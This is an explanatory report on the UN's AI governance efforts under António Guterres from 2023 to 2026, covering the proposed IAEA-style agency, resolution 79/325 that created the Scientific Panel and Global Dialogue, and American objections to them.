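# António Guterres and the United Nations' work on AI governance, 2023 to 2026

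## 2023: Guterres backs an AI agency modelled on the nuclear watchdog

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General of the United Nations in January 2017 and leaves office at the end of December 2026. From 2023 he pressed the UN's 193 member states to build international institutions for artificial intelligence. He first suggested an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material. In August 2025 the member states instead created a panel of scientists to assess the evidence about AI and a yearly meeting to discuss how to govern it, and neither can bind a government or a company.

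The UN's rules explain part of that outcome. The Secretary-General, who heads the organisation's staff, can commission experts, publish proposals, invite governments to talk and warn the Security Council of a threat to peace, but he cannot make rules for states. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, can pass a resolution on almost any subject. Outside the UN's budget and internal affairs, though, its resolutions are recommendations, and a government that ignores one generally breaks no law. Governments that want binding rules usually negotiate a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. The Security Council, by contrast, can take decisions, including sanctions, that every UN member must carry out. Such a decision needs the votes of nine of the council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and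 the United States) can veto it.

### The proposal

Guterres called the press conference of 12 June 2023 to present a policy brief on disinformation, and an AI agency came up only because a reporter asked whether the UN should bring governments together on AI. He replied that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. When the reporter pressed him for details, he said that only member states could create such a body. He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited".

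He did not describe the agency's design any further. In the same press conference he doubted that fixed rules would suit AI, because norms agreed today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He expected to rely mostly on codes of conduct and other soft law, reserving binding law for a few red lines such as autonomous weapons. This preference for soft law is in tension with the nuclear model, because a nuclear inspectorate's authority rests on treaties.

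Three weeks earlier, on 22 May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee systems far beyond human ability. The company's version was narrower, covering only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power and leaving everything below it free of licences and audits. It was also stronger, because an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The IAEA has no comparable power to decide which reactors a country may run. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme workable, and that companies could begin voluntarily before any country legislated.

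Guterres returned to the subject on 18 July, when the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and now named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible models. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. ICAO writes technical standards for international aviation and audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports, but leaves enforcement to them. The IPCC reviews published climate research and has no authority over anyone. Guterres did not choose among the three, but he wanted the new body to administer "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which goes well beyond what the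 IPCC does.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed an AI agency at the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). According to the meeting record, Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and questioned whether the Council should discuss the topic. China supported a central coordinating role for the UN but insisted that countries be free to build AI rules suited to their own conditions. The United States discussed voluntary guidelines but not the agency. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework. Brazil was wary of treating AI mainly as a security matter and thought the General Assembly was a better place for a long discussion. The permanent members could not have used their vetoes to stop other states from founding an agency by treaty, but without the leading AI powers it would have had little to inspect.

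### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's Statute took just under three years to negotiate and entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the agency's legal history. The agency uses its inspection system, which it calls safeguards, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 agree not to acquire them. Each must also conclude a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In return, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, the nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament and sharing peaceful nuclear technology with states that comply.

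Next the state submits an initial report, which the Arms Control Association describes as a declaration of the type and quantity of its nuclear material. Inspectors then check whether that declaration is correct and complete. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, they audit a facility's records, verify its stock, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras for monitoring between visits. Routine inspections reach only the points in a facility through which nuclear material should flow. Inspectors need wider access to look for undeclared activity. Many states have granted this access by signing an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and in some circumstances with two hours' notice.

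If the inspectors find a breach, the response is political. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, as the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) explains, the agency's Director General reports the case to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the breach and must report the case to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the Board can suspend or end the agency's assistance, though this puts little pressure on a country that does not need it.

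The IAEA's enforcement power is mainly the power to inspect, within limits that each state has accepted. It has very little power to order changes or impose penalties, and serious penalties have to come from the Security Council.

Iran has tested this arrangement twice. The Board referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council then adopted six resolutions demanding action on its nuclear programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the research arm of the US Congress. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. It referred Iran to the Council fifteen months later, in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, and Russia and China voted against, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports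 Iran to the UN Security Council*, judged sanctions unlikely because both countries hold a veto. An AI agency that copied the IAEA would have the same weakness, and the leading AI developers are based in two of the countries with a veto, the United States and China.

### Whether the comparison holds

In his July speech, Guterres had listed three features of AI that would complicate any attempt to govern it. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. Unlike nuclear material, AI tools could move around the world and leave very little trace. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

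Two arms-control specialists had already concluded that such differences ruled out the nuclear model. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful but argued that they depend on controlling a physical material. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a state that cannot get the material cannot build the bomb, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of it. AI is general-purpose software, which they thought difficult if not impossible to contain, especially as developers release models openly. They concluded that IAEA-style verification would not work. They also pointed out that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already convinced people of the nuclear danger by 1957, when the IAEA was founded, whereas in 2023 they saw no hard scientific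 evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They preferred an international body closer to the IPCC.

The Iranian case supports their point about physical evidence. Inspectors could still find uranium traces years after the end of the secret weapons programme that Western officials suspect produced them, which closed in 2003. Copying an AI model onto a drive leaves no comparable trace.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, accepts this about finished models but not about training them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that training the most advanced systems takes enormous, expensive and visible infrastructure. He projects that a single training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. One to three companies control many steps of the supply chain, whereas each item on the international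 list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agency could therefore monitor chips and data centres instead of uranium.

Belfield's International AI Agency would start by checking that companies had published what they promised, then add remote monitoring and, finally, on-site inspections. In one remote monitoring scheme, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips picked at random in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. To make states join, Belfield would deny advanced chips to any country without a certified regime, which is the NPT's bargain applied to chips instead of reactors. He acknowledges that the case for the plan would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres less necessary.

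Monitoring hardware would not help with models that are already public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its developer has released it for download, so an agency that monitors hardware could govern only future models. Even then, a developer could get around a threshold by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold.

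Chips partly solve the problem of traces, because large data centres show up in electricity records and on infrared images. But chips are not radioactive, so border detectors will not catch smuggled ones, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained modest models on machines spread across continents. Judging what an AI system can do is a harder problem. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build a bomb, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector may have to be as capable as an AI system to judge its abilities. Monitoring hardware shows how much computing took place but could miss a dangerous ability.

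The leading role of private firms looks the least serious of the three. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, and each government answers for the plants on its territory, whoever runs them. AI companies could fit the same pattern if national law obliged them to report, which is why Belfield starts from domestic regulation. So far, nobody has had the authority to ask for this information. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. She rated a public database of open-source information highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gave a low rating to an itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the counterpart of a nuclear plant's stock list, because a central body would need the power to demand it.

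The technology was not ready either. Ansari assessed twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips to count their calculations, were the least mature. He cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. So in 2023 no agency could have metered AI training the way the IAEA accounts for uranium, whatever governments had decided. The comparison works fairly well for the hardware used in training but badly for the trained models.

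### The Advisory Body

In October 2023, Guterres used his own authority to set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts from government, business, the technology community, civil society and universities. They served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations did not commit any government. In *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways to use it for the UN's development goals. He also wanted the group to consider how to link the governance initiatives already under way.

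In his launch statement, Guterres did not mention the IAEA or a new agency. He directed the group's work towards the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders planned for September 2024, and particularly towards the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states would negotiate.

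## 2024 and 2025: The Global Digital Compact and the resolution that created two UN bodies

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN's page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. One of its two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Guterres's terms of reference had invited the group to work out the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. The members decided not to recommend one and instead proposed seven smaller measures.

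Two of these became the bodies that exist today. A scientific panel of unpaid experts would publish an annual report, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports whenever a new risk emerged. A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year, partly so that states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. For poorer countries, the members proposed a network of training centres and a global fund to pay for computing power, data and models. They also proposed common principles for the data that developers use to train AI, an exchange where standards bodies would keep a register of agreed definitions and tests, and a small AI office on the Secretary-General's staff to support the rest.

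### The countries left out

The Advisory Body's main argument for involving the UN was that most of the world was not part of the existing initiatives. It counted the parties to seven of them, all outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7 ministers' statement of 2023 and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54 countries and 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group. All 29 countries in the UN group made up of western Europe and its partners had joined at least one.

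The choice of sample partly explains this result. The seven countries at the top are the members of the G7, and hardly any other country could have had a full score because one of the seven initiatives was the G7's own statement. The sample also left out agreements made within the UN system, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The figure of 118 is harder to attribute to the sample, because a single endorsement was enough to keep a country out of that count.

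The Advisory Body wanted these countries included partly for fairness and partly because AI crosses borders and companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest. The count of 118 supports the fairness argument better than the practical one, because few of the countries on the list were developing advanced models. China, for instance, is not on it because it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. People in the 118 countries would still use AI systems, and be harmed by faulty ones, under rules that other governments had written.

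### When an agency might become necessary

The members did not propose an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They said that nobody had yet made the case for one, and that their consultations had found little interest among governments in "an expensive new organization". They had also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

The members left open the option of creating an agency. They thought states might need this stronger institution if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, and they suggested some thresholds: developers coming close to building systems that nobody could control or contain; someone deploying systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state; or AI showing signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024. The agency could then set safety standards,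 monitor systems that threatened international peace, investigate incidents and check whether states met their obligations.

As the members recognised, the weakness of this plan is that a response which begins only when a threat appears may come too late, because AI moves so fast. They wanted the scientific panel to monitor the question by commissioning research for its quarterly digests. But they did not say how to measure the thresholds, and they left it to member states to decide whether to start formal talks. A government that did not want an agency could always argue that the threshold had not yet been reached.

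### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024 world leaders adopted the *Global Digital Compact* at the UN's Summit of the Future, as an annex to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that more than ten states had objected to the compact under the silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline, and that Russia tried to amend the Pact as the summit opened.

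The last of the Compact's five objectives is about AI, and the others cover subjects such as internet access and data. States pledged to govern AI "in the public interest" and to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. They did not define these terms or set a deadline for fulfilling the pledges, and they agreed to carry out the whole Compact while respecting "national policies and priorities". Their firmest commitments on AI were to establish a scientific panel, which would produce "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

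So governments took up the Advisory Body's first two proposals, although they left nearly all the details to later negotiations. They weakened most of the others:

- In place of a standards exchange, they called on standards organisations to work together.
- In place of a new training network, they encouraged partnerships and promised to make use of existing UN programmes.
- They did not create the global fund. They asked Guterres to develop options for voluntary financing that would "take into account" the idea.
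- The AI office became a request for a plan for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work in general, built out of the one that already served Guterres's technology envoy.

States came closest to dropping the framework for AI training data. They asked an existing UN commission to set up a working group on data governance, but did not give it AI training data as a specific task. They also left out the voluntary sharing of incidents, and the Compact does not mention a future agency or the thresholds for creating one.

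### Resolution 79/325: the Scientific Panel

Governments took another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which has a short preamble and twelve clauses.

Clause 1 establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They have no mandate to run their own experiments and no right to demand information from a company or test its models. Each year they produce one summary report, plus thematic briefs when they think them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could report, for example, that a common safety test misses certain dangerous abilities, but could not advise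 governments to require a better test.

The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue. Governments have no right to approve that report, whereas at the IPCC, the climate science panel, they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

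Clause 2 requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, and Panel members to keep their disclosures up to date. Disclosing a conflict does not disqualify anyone, so an employee of an AI company can serve after declaring the job. The clause does not specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or what happens to a member who leaves something out.

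Under clause 3, the Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. He must consider expertise, regional and gender balance, countries' different levels of technological development, and nominations from member states. UN employees cannot serve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, can have at most four of the 40 seats between them.

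### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which clause 4 establishes, is a place for governments and others with an interest in AI to exchange experience. Its seven themes are:

- safe and trustworthy systems
- the gaps in skills and computing power between countries
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- the compatibility of different countries' rules
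- human rights
- transparency and human oversight
- open-source software, data and models

Under clause 5, the Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days. The meetings take place alongside an existing UN conference and alternate between Geneva and New York. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. Clause 6 schedules a launch event for September 2025, followed by meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Geneva meeting is alongside AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, and the New York meeting is alongside a UN forum on science and technology.

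Under clause 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary of the meeting. Because the summary is theirs, governments do not have to agree on its wording, and nobody has to act on it.

Only clause 8 calls for governments to agree on anything of substance. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Compact. Governments could satisfy the clause by listing subjects they consider important. They could also agree on something more specific, such as which kinds of AI incident states should report to one another, but the clause does not require this.

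### Money, military AI and the 2027 review

Clause 9 encourages UN agencies to use the two bodies' work when helping countries build their own AI skills and equipment, which the UN calls capacity-building. Clause 10 requires the Secretary-General to find staff for the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", meaning the General Assembly provided no new money to run them.

Clause 11 invites states, companies, foundations and other donors to make up the difference through voluntary contributions, which must be public. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported concern among experts that the UN office serving both bodies would apparently rely on such gifts, including from technology firms. That could make the funding unreliable and expose the work to political or corporate pressure. The concern seems justified, because the conflict-of-interest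 rule in clause 2 covers the Panel's members but not its donors. Public disclosure is the only safeguard the resolution applies to donors, and it would do little to help if one withdrew a large gift.

The preamble limits the resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", and adds that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". This limit can be hard to apply because armies and civilians often use the same models. The wording excludes a purpose, not a type of system, so the Panel can probably assess a general-purpose model that soldiers also use, as long as it leaves out their use of it. It probably could not assess how well an AI system selects military targets. Guterres had wanted governments to address autonomous weapons in a separate treaty, which he hoped they would conclude by 2026.

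The General Assembly will review the Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and clause 12 provides that it "may" then decide whether the two bodies continue. The Panel's first members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly could therefore rewrite the Panel's mandate, or end the Panel, while they are still serving.

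### What changed in the negotiations

UN ambassadors Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica ran the talks as co-facilitators, a role that involves chairing and drafting the text. The Assembly's president had chosen them in November 2024, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Consultations began in January 2025, and the first full draft followed on 19 March, according to the UN's timeline, *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

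Early drafts were more ambitious in some respects. The May version proposed an independent committee to help oversee the choice of Panel members, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). It also included a plan for the General Assembly to adopt a declaration on AI governance, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* from CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups. Neither proposal remained by June. The table compares the 4 June, 24 June and 17 July drafts of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* and the final text.

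| | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Recalls only that the Compact concerns the non-military domain | The resolution "does not touch" military development or use | The exclusion also covers the activities of both bodies | Same as 17 July |
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
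| Nominations from states | Due consideration, along with other nominations | Same as 4 June | No mention | Due consideration, with no mention of other nominations |
| Panel's updates to the General Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Text on AI governance for states to agree | A chapter in the 2027 review | A separate General Assembly resolution before the review | A declaration, as an input to the review | "Common understandings", as an input to the review |

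The exclusion of military AI grew in two steps. The June 4 wording only described the Compact, so a Panel member could have argued that it did not restrict the Panel. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, still warned that it might exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. The later drafts strengthened the exclusion rather than narrowing it, and ruled out the argument that it did not apply to the Panel.

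The rule on conflicts of interest became compulsory but lost some detail. Under the 4 June version, candidates were to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, while the wording from 24 June covered "all" conflicts. A candidate with shares in an AI company would have to declare them under either version, but one who hoped to work for the company later might think that only the earlier wording required disclosure.

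The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that negotiates together with China, refused to support the 4 June draft, according to Global Partners Digital. It wanted more help for developing countries and a leading role for governments. The next draft added a passage on capacity-building and the plan for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. Global Partners Digital, by contrast, had urged that the Dialogue avoid outcomes negotiated only by states, because these would exclude civil society.

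The planned resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and by 17 July it had become a declaration. That draft was placed under the silence procedure, which gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). A further revision was dated 1 August, and the President of the General Assembly circulated the final draft later that month, according to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The final text reduced the declaration to common understandings and changed "negotiations" to "consultations". CADE considers this the most significant change from the July draft.

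In exchange, developing countries kept the language on capacity-building and regained a reference to states' nominations for the Panel. Iraq's delegation listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among the G77's priorities in the group's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). The group joined the consensus even though clause 8 provided only a modest version of that outcome.

### Adoption without a vote

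The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN library's record. This means that no government asked for one, which is a weaker sign of support than 193 votes in favour. The United States let the AI resolution pass, but at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states. It cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

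The United States did not sponsor the resolution, although Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* says it did, along with 123 co-sponsors. The UN library's catalogue lists the President of the General Assembly as the submitter of the draft, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States led an earlier General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, which may explain the mistake.

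### What Guterres asked for and what he got

In a statement published by the United Nations (2025), Guterres "warmly" welcomed the two bodies and called them a significant step forward. They do only part of the work he had described to the Security Council in July 2023. He had wanted a UN entity to gather expertise and make it available to all countries, and the Panel does this, within the limits of published research. He had suggested that the entity could also support joint research and development of AI tools for poorer countries. Neither body has that task, though UN agencies may draw on their findings when they run such projects.

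The resolution creates none of the monitoring mechanisms that Guterres had wanted the entity to administer, and it gives neither body the authority to run one. The Panel can report that a risk is growing, and the Dialogue can discuss the report. Governments would have to negotiate any monitoring system separately. The resolution's timetable requires them to try to agree on which problems to prioritize only once, during the 2027 consultations.

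## September 2025 to mid-2026: Objections that the UN claims too much and can enforce too little

The United States turned against the idea behind the resolution less than a month after letting it pass. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

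Kratsios argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and raises the danger that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also dismissed worries about "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. He proposed instead an export programme that would supply other countries with complete packages of American AI technology, on which they could build their own systems. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, see this as a way to set standards without negotiating them, because countries that adopt the technology tend to adopt its standards.

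This was a sharper break with past policy than the administration's earlier statements. The United States had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, and the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, under Joe Biden. Doubts about the UN in particular were older, and Devex had reported that the Biden administration was dampening the organisation's ambitions for AI. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump himself proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role", though the Council on Foreign Relations noted that he gave no details.

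Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, replied that the United States had misrepresented the organisation's plans. He said in NBC News Clone's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that regulation would stay with sovereign states and the new bodies would only give governments a place to cooperate. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that the UN should play a central role. Russia again questioned whether the Council should deal with AI in general, and complained that Western states had too many of its seats.

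### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly considered the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Scientific Panel from more than 2,600 candidates. It had adopted the resolution without a vote and could have appointed the panel the same way, but the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

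Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The US delegation argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. Lovelace added that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's 40 members.

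On the last point, Guterres answered in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office had independently reviewed the candidates. This only partly answers the objection, because it does not explain why these 40 were chosen, and the digital office belongs to the Secretary-General's own staff. Britain, which supported the Panel, also urged its members to be more open by publishing their rules for using evidence, writing reports and handling disagreements.

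Ukraine abstained for a separate reason. It supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the AI regulation expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39 candidates.

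Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The G77 credited Guterres with making the list geographically broad, and argued that developing countries needed impartial scientific advice to develop their own technology and policies. It also asked for international frameworks that respect national sovereignty. The United States had invoked the same principle against the Panel to defend its freedom from other countries' rules, whereas many poorer governments were worried about depending on foreign technology.

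Spain replied for itself and Costa Rica, the two countries that had steered the negotiations. Its representative said that AI makes states depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone, and offered to host the Panel's first meeting in person. Eight days later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios again said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

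### Whether a body without powers can overreach

The complaint about the UN's mandate is weak if taken literally. The General Assembly may discuss almost any subject, the United States had allowed the resolution to pass six months earlier, and neither body can order a government to do anything.

The objection that the UN claims too much is more persuasive as a worry about the future. Tony Oweke negotiated the resolution for 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) points out that governments could use the review of the Global Digital Compact, which he expects between October 2027 and August 2028, to add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or to start work on a legally binding agreement. Those 134 countries are a majority of the Assembly. A government that expects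 to lose such votes has a reason to object early, before the new institutions acquire staff and supporters. It could still refuse to join a treaty, but its companies might have to meet the treaty's standards in countries that joined.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects to a different kind of overreach. It questions whether the UN wants the best possible research on safe AI or rules that spread AI's benefits more evenly, and calls it somewhat naive to expect rules on producing a technology to also distribute its benefits fairly. The Panel's mandate does cover both risks and opportunities, so its 40 members have to divide their time between them.

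Some evidence supports the fear of authoritarian influence. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that during the negotiations Iran insisted that the choice of experts stay "firmly under the authority of Member States", and other governments quietly agreed. But the final resolution left the recommendations to the Secretary-General. China and the United States each have two members on the Panel, and four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. China has more influence in the General Assembly, where it negotiates alongside the Group of 77, and an American boycott would probably increase it. Caroli and Mande think the United States has left a gap in leadership that China appears ready to fill.

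### Why critics expect little from the new bodies

Other critics thought the UN had too little power. Chatham House expected both bodies to be "mostly powerless". Amaj Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who founded an AI company, feared a repeat of climate and nuclear agreements whose grand commitments faltered because nobody could enforce them.

Suppose the Panel concludes from published research that a popular AI model helps criminals write malicious software. The Panel has no right to see the developer's internal tests or inspect the model. It can publish a brief and present its findings at the next Dialogue, where governments can discuss them for up to two days. If the General Assembly then called on the company to fix the model, the company could refuse without breaking any law or facing any penalty.

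By contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine general-purpose model providers that break the EU's AI Act. The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* counts the act among the few binding frameworks in force anywhere. American and Chinese developers that want European customers have to take its rules seriously, regardless of their governments' views of the UN.

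The new bodies are also short of money. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) reports that they have no budget of their own, and that the digital office supporting them had secured only a handful of permanent posts and relied heavily on donations while the UN was making deep staff cuts. AEI adds that the Panel's members are unpaid, so scientists from poorer countries may struggle to find the time. Money was still short in June 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, asked governments to fund more in-person meetings, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He credited a meeting in Madrid that April with getting the Panel's work moving.

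The UN's process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Nearly six months passed between the resolution and the appointment of the Panel, and more than ten before the first full Dialogue. Vidisha Mishra and Nicole Manger, who support the new bodies, called that wait "an eternity in AI timelines". Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, acknowledged the problem when she introduced Bengio, contrasting the speed of AI with "how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be". Meeting only once a year would be most limiting in an emergency. AEI doubts that institutions built on consensus could respond in time to a sudden AI crisis, since governments struggle to cooperate even on dangers they can foresee.

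More staff and faster meetings would not give the UN power over the countries and companies that lead in AI. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while over 150 countries have none, according to ITU figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). AEI argues that if either the United States or China refuses to take part, anything the UN decides will be "effectively impotent". In September 2023, Guterres had similarly conceded that the UN "has no power at all" to bring the superpowers together, according to Axios' *UN deadlocked over regulating AI* (2023).

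The companies are more willing to attend than the American government. The United States skipped the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, but Microsoft and Meta both spoke there. Caroli and Mande think the companies value the chance to build trust, improve their reputations and find new business. Those are reasons to send a speaker, but they would not necessarily lead a company to accept a costly rule.

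The objection that the UN can enforce too little and the American objection that it claims too much weaken each other. A body that nobody has to obey can hardly dictate AI policy to the United States, and American opposition is one of the main reasons to expect the UN's work to have little effect.

### What the climate panel did and did not achieve

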